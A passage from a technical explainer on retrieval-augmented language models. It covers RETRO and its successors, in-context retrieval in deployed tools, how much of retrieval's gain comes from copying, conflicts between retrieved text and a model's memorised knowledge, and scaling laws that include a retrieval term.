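*Surface-Based Retrieval Reduces Perplexity of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2023) reports that the benefit of retrieval in a RETRO model correlated more strongly with the number of tokens the retrieved text shared with the correct text than with the similarity of their embeddings. The extra layers may therefore match words more than Borgeaud and colleagues hoped.

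### Converting existing models, RETRO++ and InstructRetro

Developers who already have a trained model can add RETRO's encoder and cross-attention steps and train only those. In the 7-billion-weight model, the new parts make up less than 10 percent of the weights. Borgeaud and colleagues trained them on 6 million sequences, 3 percent of the number they used for pretraining. The converted model did almost as well as one trained with retrieval from the start.

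Conversion keeps the original weights frozen, so it removes no knowledge from them. If an operator switches retrieval off, the program skips the new steps and the model behaves exactly as it did before conversion.

DeepMind never released RETRO's code or weights. In *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023), Wang, Ping and colleagues rebuilt it at NVIDIA in sizes from 148 million to 9.5 billion weights, with a database of 330 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained ordinary transformers, which they call GPT, on the same text. Pretraining with retrieval took about 25 percent more processor time.

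Their version also pads any input on the left, so that the most recent tokens always form a complete chunk to search with, and lets an operator choose how often to search. Searching at every token keeps the results relevant, which suits short answers, while searching every 64 tokens takes less compute, which suits long passages.

Their main change, which they named RETRO++, was to put the best passage in the prompt and leave only the others to the encoder. The results on Natural Questions, after training on the task, were:

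| Model | Correct answers (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT without retrieval | 36.1 |
| RETRO, with all passages in the encoder | 40.9 |
| GPT with passages in the prompt | 50.9 |
| RETRO++ | 54.1 |

RETRO++, which moves a single retrieved passage into the prompt, scored 13.2 points higher than RETRO. An ordinary GPT with passages in its prompt beat RETRO by ten points, despite having no special layers and no retrieval in pretraining. RETRO++ scored higher than this GPT, so pretraining with retrieval also helped, but much less.

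The same group then built a far larger model in *InstructRetro* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023). They started with a GPT of 43 billion weights that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Adding an encoder and cross-attention brought it to 48 billion weights. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens while it retrieved from a database of 1.2 trillion tokens. This took only 2.58 percent more processor time than training the plain GPT on the same total of 1.2 trillion tokens.

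Unlike Borgeaud and colleagues, they trained all the weights, not just the new ones. In a test on a smaller model, this gave lower perplexity than freezing the original weights. But it also means that with retrieval off, the model no longer behaves exactly as it did before this training.

Wang and colleagues then instruction-tuned the model, training it on examples of requests and good responses. They switched the encoder off during this stage because searching the pretraining text for these examples tended to return irrelevant results. They compared the model with a GPT trained on the same data, giving both models their passages in the prompt. The model that had trained with retrieval scored on average 7 percent higher across eight short-answer tasks, 10 percent higher across four long-answer tasks and 16 percent higher across three summarisation tasks. The summarisation figure depends heavily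 on one set of government reports, where the improvement was 39 percent, compared with 4 to 5 percent on the other two sets.

These results came from the model with its encoder still switched off. Switching the encoder on didn't help. The model answered 38.6 percent of Natural Questions correctly with the encoder on and 38.9 percent with it off, compared with 37.0 percent for the GPT. Comparing the model with the encoder on and off is somewhat unfair to the encoder, since the model hadn't used it during instruction tuning. Still, the remaining benefit was in the ordinary weights, which had apparently become better at using text in the prompt. The 5 billion weights added for retrieval were no longer needed after training.

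### Retrieval in context

The simplest way to give a model retrieved text is to put it in the prompt. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, studied this method with models that had no training in retrieval. At each step, the model predicts the next token from the retrieved text R followed by the text so far:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π (i = 1 to n) p( xᵢ | [R(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁); x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁] )

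The square brackets stand for joining two pieces of text. The formula is the usual one for a language model, but with a longer input, so the network and its weights stay the same. Every layer processes the retrieved text like any other part of the prompt.

In practice, systems search at intervals rather than before every token. Ram and colleagues found that more frequent searches improved predictions but took more time, so they searched once every four tokens. They used only the last 32 tokens as the query, because they found that a longer query diluted the most recent words, which are the most useful for predicting what comes next. In their tests, BM25, the word-matching method, worked better than three neural retrievers, including the BERT embeddings that RETRO uses. With a single passage of about 100 words in the prompt, GPT-2 models predicted text as well as models two to three times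 their size.

Frequent searching takes a lot of computation when the retrieved passage is placed before the rest of the text. Replacing the passage changes the context of every later token, so the network has to process all of them again. For a text of 1,024 tokens, searching every four tokens means doing this 256 times. RETRO would search 16 times and could keep its earlier calculations. Chatbots mostly avoid this by searching before they answer rather than while they write.

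A language model has to process the text it retrieves before it can answer. *MemLLM* (2026) notes that retrieved passages typically run to thousands of tokens while the answers are short, so processing the prompt takes up most of the response time. Some systems therefore process each chunk in advance and store the intermediate values that attention needs. But values computed from a chunk alone don't reflect the text that will surround it in the prompt. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), most such systems compensate with extra training or by recomputing the values for part of each chunk.

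Another option is to give each passage its own prompt and average the model's predictions, as the original RAG system did. *RA-DIT* (2023) does this with all the prompts in parallel. Each prompt stays short, but the model must run once per passage, and no run can combine facts from two passages.

Models don't always make good use of a retrieved passage. When Wang and colleagues added the top search result before nine kinds of test question, the average accuracy of their GPT models fell from between 47 and 60 percent to about 24.5 percent. They suspected that the models gave too much weight to irrelevant text. Many of the tasks needed no outside facts, so this was a harsh test. Ram and colleagues saw gains from much the same method, but they measured text prediction, where a related passage nearly always contains some useful words.

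Instruction tuning makes models better at using passages in the prompt. It raised the largest GPT's score on Natural Questions, with passages supplied, from 24.4 to 29.8 percent without any training on that task. This was convenient for retrieval in context because developers already had other reasons to tune their models to follow instructions.

RETRO was adopted slowly, which Ram and colleagues attributed to the need to change the architecture and retrain the model. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024) argues for pretraining with retrieval but concedes that it often brings large extra training costs or substantial changes to the model. Retrieval in context works with any language model, including one available only through an online interface. A developer can also replace the model, the database or the retriever without changing the other two. After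 InstructRetro, it was hard to argue that RETRO's special layers improved the model enough to justify the extra training and architectural changes.

### What deployed models use

The largest laboratories' developer documentation describes adding retrieved text to the model's context, usually with the model deciding when to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude writes a query when a question seems to need current or specialised information. Anthropic's servers run the search and return the results, and Claude can then search again or answer. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison can take ten or more.

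In basic web search, all the results go into the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. Anthropic charges for them as input tokens on that turn and on every later turn of the conversation. In the documentation's example, asking when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born uses 6,039 input tokens with one search. In newer versions of the tool, Claude can write a short program that filters the results first, so only the relevant parts enter the context window. Developers with their own database can pass Claude retrieved passages in a message or as the output of a custom tool.

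OpenAI and Google offer similar tools for searching a customer's files. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-6.2 Astra controls when the file search tool runs and receives passages that match the query by meaning or by keywords. According to OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, the underlying search system splits files into chunks of 800 tokens by default, with each chunk overlapping the next by 400. A search returns up to ten results by default, or as many as 8,000 tokens of text. Developers can request fewer results to save tokens and time, but this may reduce the quality of the answer. Google's File Search also splits and indexes files, then gives Gemini the retrieved text as context.

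None of these documents mentions layers like RETRO's, and no deployed general-purpose model is publicly known to have them. Laboratories reveal little about the architecture of their closed models, so an undisclosed exception is possible. But the tools don't need such layers, and charging for search results as input tokens is consistent with putting the results in the prompt.

Some deployed models have layers that look things up in a table. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a design for these layers, called Engram, in two blocks of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and in a Qwen model. Engram uses a fixed formula to convert the last few tokens into row numbers in a large table, then fetches the lists of numbers stored in those rows. The network compares these lists with its current context and reduces their influence if they don't fit.

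Engram, like RETRO, aims to add memory without adding much computation. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced it, found that prediction improved steadily as Engram's lookup table grew to about 13 billion weights, with no increase in computation per token. But training sets the table's contents, as it does the rest of the network's weights. The rows contain no documents that a person could read, correct or delete, so for purposes of control they count as knowledge in the weights.

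Researchers are still working on ways to read retrieved text inside the network. *Retrieval from Within* (2026) uses a model's own cross-attention both to search for text and to read it, and trains only about 164,000 additional weights for the search. The method requires a separate encoder, which most language models lack. *UNREAL* (2026) adapts the idea to models without one. In November 2026, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* still listed retrieval into the attention layers, rather than the prompt, as a direction for future work.

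## What retrieval changes in the model's output: copying, facts, reasoning and conflicts

A retrieved passage can improve a model's score in several ways. It may contain the test text, which the model only has to copy. It may state a fact that the weights lack, or show a method that the model can apply to a new problem. A perplexity or accuracy figure does not separate these gains, although a user would value them very differently.

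### How much of the gain is copying

Test overlap is evaluation text that also appears in the database or the training data. It can inflate any model's score, and a retrieval model can also look up the text word for word during the test. Borgeaud and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing every training document that was at least 80 percent similar to a test document, judged by shared runs of 13 tokens. This check compares whole documents, so a long web page that quotes two paragraphs of a test article can still pass.

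Their results on Wikitext103, a test made of Wikipedia articles, show how much overlap can matter:

| Database | Size (billion tokens) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.97 |
| 1 percent of MassiveText | 18 | 20.33 |
| 10 percent of MassiveText | 179 | 14.95 |
| C4 (a cleaned web crawl) | 174 | 10.23 |
| Full evaluation database | 1,792 | 3.92 |

With the full database, RETRO's average loss on Wikitext103 falls from 4.5 bits per token to less than 2, which corresponds to a perplexity of 3.92. The best model without retrieval that Borgeaud and colleagues list has a perplexity of 10.81. They attribute RETRO's result partly to copied passages of Wikitext103 that their filter missed, so it is weak evidence of how well RETRO would predict new text.

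To measure the effect of overlap, they cut the test documents into chunks of up to 64 tokens and retrieved the ten closest passages in the training data for each chunk. They then found the longest run of consecutive tokens that the chunk shared with any of these passages. Dividing the length of this run by the length of the chunk gives an overlap r between 0 and 1. Finally, they recomputed the score using only chunks whose overlap was no higher than a threshold α:

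bits per byte(α) = total loss in bits on chunks with r ≤ α ÷ total bytes in those chunks

Suppose three 64-token chunks share runs of 4, 16 and 64 tokens with the training data. Their overlaps are 0.06, 0.25 and 1. A threshold of 0.125, which allows runs of up to 8 tokens, keeps only the first chunk.

On C4 and Wikitext103, lowering the threshold worsened the scores of both RETRO and the ordinary model. RETRO's score worsened faster, which means it had benefited more from overlap, but it still predicted better than the ordinary model at every threshold, including 0.125. RETRO also did better at every model size on Wikipedia articles that editors had added or heavily revised after the database was complete. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that only a modest fraction of RETRO's gains came from test overlap.

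Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues disputed this in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). A chunk can pass the 8-token threshold and still contain many shorter runs that also appear in the retrieved text, and the whole improvement might come from those. They therefore measured overlap for each token as the length of the longest run of tokens that ends with it and also appears in a retrieved passage. If the passage reads "beavers build dams" and the test text reads "some beavers build homes", the counts are 0 for "some", 1 for "beavers", 2 for "build" and 0 for "homes".

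Norlund and colleagues rebuilt RETRO with 425 million weights and a database of 52 billion tokens, then compared its predictions with retrieval on and off. Retrieval reduced the loss by 11 percent overall, by 42 percent on computer code and by only 3 percent on Wikipedia. Almost all of the reduction came from tokens that appeared in the retrieved passages. On other tokens, retrieval helped in some cases and hurt in others, with a slightly negative net effect. When a token and the four before it all matched a retrieved passage, the average loss was only 6 percent of the loss on tokens with no overlap. The researchers suggest that the model enters a "copy mode" once the preceding words match a passage.

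The 6 percent figure probably exaggerates the effect, because many five-token runs are stock phrases that any model predicts easily. Comparing results with retrieval on and off avoids this problem, but doesn't separate mechanical copying from good use of a fact. Suppose the passage says that Dickens was born in Portsmouth, and the test text says that the novelist came from Portsmouth. "Portsmouth" has a count of 1, but to predict it the model has to identify the passage as relevant. Retrieved facts mostly help with words that appear in the passage, so both copying and using facts would produce gains on overlapping tokens. The experiment shows that this small RETRO gained almost nothing on words that the passages didn't contain.

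Shao and colleagues filtered the retrieved text instead of the test text. Their standard filter for text prediction discards a passage that shares 32 consecutive words with the text to be predicted, or that is at least 80 percent similar to it by the 13-word measure. They found the 32-word rule essential because the similarity measure alone let near-identical documents through. A stricter version discards any passage that shares 8 consecutive words. With retrieval, Llama 2 7B predicted text best with no filter and worst with the strictest one, though still better than without retrieval. Shao and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit for text prediction came from overlap.

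These experiments indicate that retrieval does improve text prediction, but by much less than the unfiltered perplexities suggest. Much of the improvement comes from copying words from the retrieved text. It is still unclear how much of the rest requires the model to understand a passage.

Copying can be what a user wants. When Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening lines of *Hamlet*, the model with retrieval continued Shakespeare's text with only a few mistakes. With retrieval off, it made up dialogue in the right style and ended up repeating "Approach me not."

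Overlap also affects question-answering tests, though less consistently. Stricter filtering barely changed Llama 2's score on Natural Questions. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) found 14.1 percent of MMLU and 32.0 percent of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, in widely used open training datasets. When the researchers removed retrieved documents that overlapped with the questions, the gain from retrieval hardly changed on MMLU. It shrank more on MATH-500 but remained substantial.

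Live web search carries a greater risk, because well-known tests and their answers are widely available online. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Google results, both unfiltered and with any paragraph removed that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. On MMLU, the model scored 68.9 percent without retrieval, 73.1 percent with unfiltered results and 70.5 percent with filtered ones. On MMLU Pro, the scores were 39.8, 46.4 and 42.8 percent. More than half of the apparent gain on each test depended on the removed paragraphs, though some of these may have been legitimate explanations that shared the question's wording.

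### Finding facts and reasoning with them

Even weak models can answer a factual question from a good passage, because they only have to find the answer and repeat it. Shao and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of models trained on up to 300 billion tokens, with OLMo, a family trained on up to 2 or 3 trillion tokens of better text. With retrieval, the two families did about equally well on TriviaQA and Natural Questions for the same amount of training computation. Models seem to learn to extract facts from passages early in training.

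Pythia scored close to random guessing on MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, even with 12 billion weights and the full database. OLMo improved on both tests with retrieval. Retrieved passages seem to help with such questions only once a model can already do some of the reasoning itself.

Capable models also gain more on factual questions. With MassiveDS, Llama 2 7B gained 12.9 points on TriviaQA and 8.0 on Natural Questions, but only 3.5 on MMLU and 2.8 on MedQA. The contrast is sharpest in the results of Fang and colleagues, who tested Llama 3.1 8B with a reranked search of open training datasets:

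| Test | Without retrieval (percent) | With retrieval (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.5 | 74.0 |
| MMLU | 71.6 | 77.7 |
| MATH-500 | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| GPQA | 30.6 | 34.8 |

RETRO gained nothing on the mathematics exercises that make up one subset of the Pile, a large collection of varied text. Borgeaud and colleagues suspected that the retrieved neighbours weren't useful there. That seems likely, because the solution to one equation rarely contains the solution to another.

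The effect of retrieval also depends on how the retrieved text enters the model. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LM, which mixes a tally of retrieved tokens into the model's finished prediction. They added it to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using one database of Wikipedia, news and reviews and another of about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. Each database improved predictions of its own kind of text. With the textbooks, Llama 2's perplexity on mathematical text improved from 7.90 to 7.23 (lower is better), but its score on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell from 14.8 to 13.5 percent. Retrieval also lowered most scores on the other reasoning tests, usually by less than a point.

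kNN-LM can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when it retrieves text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model without retrieval correctly answered Tesco. With kNN-LM it answered Asda, because one of the closest stored contexts ended in "Supermarket giant" and the next word was "Asda". Another question asked the model to count three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The search found contexts that came just before a number, such as "with a total completion time of", which were grammatically similar to the question but unrelated to the sum, and the answer changed from the correct 11 to 10.

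Better search would solve only part of this problem. Geng and colleagues added the test questions and answers to the database, which guaranteed that the correct answer was among the neighbours. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 23.6 to 46.4 percent on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two documents, but it still got more than half of the questions wrong. These databases held at most 610 million tokens, so a far larger one might help more.

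When retrieved text is in the prompt, every layer of the network can process it, and the results on reasoning tests are better. Earlier studies had found that simple retrieval didn't help with such tests or even made scores worse. Lyu and colleagues challenged that view with their filtered database, CompactDS:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B alone | With CompactDS | Llama 3.3 70B alone | With CompactDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
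| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The 70B model still gained on MMLU Pro and MATH, but its scores fell in all three GPQA subjects. It was already much better at GPQA questions than the smaller model, so loosely related passages helped it less and could more easily mislead it. Yet QwQ 32B, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, improved from 58.1 to 63.1 percent on the 198 hardest-to-guess GPQA questions and from 91.0 to 93.2 percent on MATH-500. Each gain is about ten questions, so the results are encouraging but far from conclusive.

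A better retriever can also help. *ReasonIR* (2025) describes one trained specifically for reasoning questions. Searching MassiveDS, it raised a Llama model's MMLU score by 3.9 points and a Qwen model's GPQA score by 7.1 points.

Retrieval can help models answer questions that involve reasoning as well as those that mainly test recall. Fang and colleagues let a model with 6.4 billion weights search the datasets it had trained on. The MMLU subjects with the largest gains included medical genetics (21.1 points), international law (17.0) and high school physics (16.9). A physics question may require both a formula and the ability to use it, and a retrieved passage can provide the formula. Fang and colleagues also suggest that the longer prompt may itself help by giving the model more text to process before it answers.

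They also found that adding retrieval changed the model's answer to 28.1 percent of MMLU questions, while roughly doubling the model's size changed 39.7 percent. They concluded that when retrieval fails to help, the model is more often ignoring the passages than being misled by them.

For hard mathematics, the most useful passage may be a solved problem with the same underlying structure. *MathNet* (2026) tested this on 35 problems. GPT-5 solved 76.8 percent without help and 86.6 percent when experts had chosen a related problem for its prompt. With so few problems, that gain is only three or four additional solutions. Examples chosen by embedding similarity helped less reliably, because some looked similar but required a different method. Results for other models were mixed, and Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the experts' examples than without them.

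### When a passage contradicts the weights

Borgeaud and colleagues proposed keeping a model up to date by replacing its database, which takes orders of magnitude less compute than retraining. They tested their model on newly written Wikipedia articles, but the database was older than the articles, so the test didn't measure the effect of updating it. The best early evidence that updating works comes from Lewis and colleagues, whose system mostly named the right world leaders when its database matched the year of the question.

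Replacing the database doesn't change the weights, so the two can disagree after an update. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before the final has Argentina as champions in its weights, while an updated database would give it a report of Spain's victory.

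Researchers usually imitate this situation by contradicting a true fact, because they can then be fairly sure which answer comes from the weights. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, to five models. In one condition, a sentence stating a wrong answer came just before the question. In another, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a further test with 100 questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the sentence:

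| Model | Sentence before the question (percent) | After the model had answered (percent) | Told to use its own knowledge (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

All five models gave the document's wrong answer every time the prompt told them to use only the document. This instruction therefore had a larger effect than anything else Jeripity Venkata varied.

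Without the sentence, the models had answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to give up. But ignorance doesn't explain the whole effect, because when the sentence came first, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 98.7 percent of the time even for the third of the questions about the best-known subjects. How well known the subject was mattered mainly when a model had already given an answer. Claude then switched to the wrong answer for 95.3 percent of the most obscure subjects and 71.7 percent of the best-known ones.

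Fouilhé and colleagues studied 31 open models with up to 32 billion weights, using prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, partly because smaller ones had memorised fewer facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so they had no memorised answer to give instead of the one in the prompt.

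Changing only the form of the question, for example from "What is the capital of Poland?" to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", could shift the same model's share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting 128 irrelevant tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the statement from 29 percent to 93 percent. In some other model families, the same kind of filler made the memorised answer more likely. A single prompt therefore can't show whether a model generally favours its memorised answers or the text it is given.

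A coherent passage had a more consistent effect. All 31 models became more likely to follow the prompt when it replaced the bare false statement with about 120 tokens of fluent text elaborating on it. This helps explain why the results differed in older experiments that Jeripity Venkata reviews. In one, researchers replaced names in existing passages, which often left other details that still fit the original name, and the models kept their memorised answers about 47 percent of the time. In another, the models read fluent passages written to support the new answer and adopted it about 96 percent of the time.

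This helps with updating, since a real news report or revised encyclopedia article is usually coherent. But an operator who adds new documents should also remove the outdated ones. In the experiments that Jeripity Venkata reviews, when retrieved passages contradicted each other, models tended to prefer the one that agreed with their weights. An article from last year that is still in the database can therefore reinforce the old answer.

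Facts that change over time may also be harder to update than fixed ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) explains that training data can contain contradictory versions of such facts, which makes a model's own knowledge of them less stable. Even so, in an earlier study cited by Jeripity Venkata, models resisted new information more when the fact was changeable. The correlation was only −0.27, but it was stronger than the correlation with the subject's popularity.

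Telling a model which source to trust works less well with full passages than with single sentences. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first tested what each model believed, then gave it passages that agreed with this belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 89.2 percent with a passage that agreed, 71.8 percent with an absurd contradiction and 33.7 percent with a plausible one. When it was told to ignore its own beliefs and answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd contradiction than with a passage that agreed. The conflict had little effect on copying a sentence from the passage.

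Sun and colleagues also found that repeating the passage made models rely on it more. This helped on tasks that called for answers from the passage and hurt on those that called for the model's own knowledge.

An operator who wants updates to take effect has reason to make the model defer to retrieved text, but this also makes it easier for a false passage to override correct knowledge. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against what they already know, and notes that nobody has tested how well this works against deliberate attacks. A model trained before July 2026 that followed such an instruction strictly might also reject a correct report that Spain had won the World Cup.

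## How much model size and training retrieval can replace

In 2021, Borgeaud and colleagues reported that RETRO performed about as well as GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two of the largest language models of the time, with 25 times fewer parameters. In later experiments, retrieval replaced a much smaller share of parameters, and the share depended heavily on the task.

### RETRO's comparisons in 2021

The claim that RETRO performs comparably to models 25 times its size is about text prediction on the Pile. Borgeaud and colleagues compared a RETRO model with 7.5 billion weights to Jurassic-1, which has 178 billion (24 times as many), and Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion (37 times as many). RETRO beat both on most subsets of the Pile. They left out GPT-3 because Jurassic-1 and Gopher outperformed it on almost every subset.

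The comparison was uncontrolled because the models had trained on different text. On books, Jurassic-1 did worse than even a plain 7-billion-weight model trained by Borgeaud and colleagues, probably because that model's training data included books. On the mathematics exercises and on chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, RETRO did no better than the plain model and worse than Jurassic-1. Some of RETRO's advantage on other tests came from copying text that appeared in both its database and the test data.

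A fairer test compared RETRO with plain models trained on the same text. On C4, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger, and the gain held steady from 150 million to 7 billion weights. Larger models could also use more retrieved text. The smallest RETRO improved with up to 10 neighbours per chunk, and the largest with up to 40. Retrieval hardly helped on Curation Corpus, where a model predicts the summary of an article it has just read, because the article already contains all the information needed for the summary.

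Ordinary models have improved much since 2021. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a finding that a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on exams such as MMLU. RETRO's factors of 10 and 25 measure its advantage over models of its time, so they may no longer hold.

### A database or a larger model

Shao and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B predicted text better with the MassiveDS database than Llama 2 13B did without it. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the 7B model needed less than 100 billion tokens of the database to outscore both the 13B model and the newer, more capable Llama 3 8B when those two ran without retrieval.

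On MMLU and MedQA, the 7B model with retrieval did not outperform the 13B model. Shao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because of the reasoning these exams require and partly because MassiveDS lacks some of the right sources, such as textbooks.

They also examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of computation between training a model and building a database. As stand-ins for models with less training, they used checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, which are copies saved partway through training. They paired each checkpoint with databases of different sizes and looked for the best score for each total amount of computation. With the same computation, the best model with a database beat the best model without one on factual questions. On MMLU and MedQA, this was true only for OLMo. A checkpoint may do worse than a model whose developers had planned to stop training at that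 point, so exactly how scores change with computation is uncertain.

### Why indexing is cheap and answering may not be

A network needs about 2 arithmetic operations per weight to process a token, and about 6 to train on it, because training also works backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight. The retriever for MassiveDS has only 177 million weights and reads each token once:

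embedding one token: 2 × 177 million = 0.35 billion operations

training a 7B model on one token: 6 × 7 billion = 42 billion operations

Training a 7B model takes about 119 times as much computation per token as embedding. Embedding all of MassiveDS therefore takes about as much computation as training a 7B model on 12 billion tokens, which is less than 1 percent of the 2 trillion tokens in OLMo 7B's full training run. Building the flat index adds no computation to this.

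A large retriever uses up most of the computation that retrieval saves. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with 8 billion weights, which takes 16 billion operations to embed each token. Training their largest model, which has 3 billion weights, takes 18 billion operations per token. For their smallest model, which has 30 million weights, embedding the largest database took nearly 12 times as much computation as training the model.

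The comparison by Shao and colleagues also leaves out the cost of answering questions. Each answer requires a search and a longer prompt. Their models read three chunks of up to 256 words, or about 1,000 tokens in all. Suppose the question itself has 50 tokens:

7B model with chunks: 2 × 7 billion × 1,050 = 14.7 trillion operations

13B model without chunks: 2 × 13 billion × 50 = 1.3 trillion operations

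The 7B model saves 12 billion operations on every token it writes, so it makes up for its extra computation only after writing about 1,100 tokens. For short factual answers, where retrieval helps most, the smaller model needs more computation than the larger one, even without counting the search. Measured by time, it would catch up sooner, because a model reads a token much faster than it writes one.

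Singh and colleagues estimated that retrieval for a million queries in their system added about 2 percent of the computation used in their largest training runs. At that rate, retrieval would use as much computation as the training after about 50 million queries, a number that a popular service could reach quickly.

### Searching the training data again

Fang and colleagues tested whether a model can benefit from searching text that it has already trained on. They trained five models on about 20 tokens per weight, then let each search the same collection of datasets, which holds about 1.2 trillion tokens. Retrieval raised the MMLU score of every model:

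| Weights (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Without retrieval (percent) | With retrieval (percent) | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 147 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.3 |
| 12.6 | 252 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| 23.3 | 503 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.7 |
| 36.8 | 786 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.2 |
| 77.8 | 1,573 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.9 |

The compute multiplier is the number of times more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without retrieval. To estimate it, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval:

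score = 0.25 + 0.6907 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ x − 22.39)))

Here x is the number of operations used in training. The curve rises from 0.25, the score for random guessing, to 0.94, which they took to be the highest achievable score. The smallest model was trained with 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 0.606 with retrieval. The curve reaches that score at 2.98 × 10²² operations, 5.3 times as many.

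Fang and colleagues concluded that retrieval becomes less effective as models grow, after an initial rise. That rise may come from the fitted curve, because the real scores don't lie exactly on it. If the scores without retrieval are also taken from the curve, the multipliers are 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 3.9, which fall and then level off. The multiplier for the largest model is also an extrapolation, since the researchers didn't train a model with 2.9 times its computation.

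In a direct comparison of scores, which doesn't depend on the curve, the 36.8B model with retrieval beat the 77.8B model without it, although the larger model took 4.2 times as much computation to train. The database therefore replaced about half the weights on MMLU, whereas MassiveDS had not raised Llama 2 7B's score on that test above the 13B model's. Fang and colleagues used a newer retriever and a reranker, which may explain part of the difference.

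The smaller models had trained on only part of the 1.2 trillion tokens, so the full database also gave them new text. To separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of extra text, Fang and colleagues built databases from random samples as large as each model's training data. On MMLU and MATH-500, these worked about as well as the full database. The models had evidently failed to retain or use much of the text they were trained on. Sample size mattered more on SimpleQA, because most of the answers are in Wikipedia and the two smallest models had trained on only a fraction of Wikipedia.

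Retrieval helped more in some subjects than in others. The average multiplier was highest, at 9.3, for a mixed group that includes the medical subjects, followed by 6.2 for science and mathematics, 3.5 for social sciences and 2.5 for the humanities.

For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data is not public, Fang and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 3.6. It rose to 11 when the model answered each question several times with varying sets of passages and took a majority vote. But voting without retrieval gave 2.1, and the multiplier excludes the computation for the repeated answers.

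They also found that the best text for training is not necessarily the best text to search. In earlier experiments by other researchers, models with 8 billion weights scored 53.4 percent on MMLU after training on DCLM, a filtered web crawl, and 42.9 percent after training on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. When Llama 3.1 8B used them as databases, it scored nearly the same with each, 76.4 percent with DCLM and 76.6 percent with FineWeb-Edu.

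### A scaling law with a retrieval term

Singh and colleagues varied model size, the amount of training text and database size together. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM. Their databases held up to 20 billion tokens, either from the training text or from a part of DCLM they had kept out of training. Each model read the five best passages for every question in nine tests.

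They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss. For a model without retrieval, they used a standard form:

P(N, D) = A(N/10⁹)^−α + B(D/10⁹)^−β + L₀

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and L₀ is the loss that would remain however large both became. With a database of R tokens, the loss is lower:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^−δ × ((D/N)/10)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

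The researchers estimated the constants separately for each test. C sets the overall size of the gain from retrieval. If δ is positive, the gain shrinks as the model gets larger, and if ζ is positive, it shrinks as the model trains on more tokens per weight. η sets how large a database has to be before it helps.

For Natural Questions, C = 0.01321, δ = 0.604, ζ = 0.258 and η = 10⁶. Take a model with 1 billion weights that has trained on 10 billion tokens. N/10⁹ and (D/N)/10 are then both 1, so only C and the logarithm remain:

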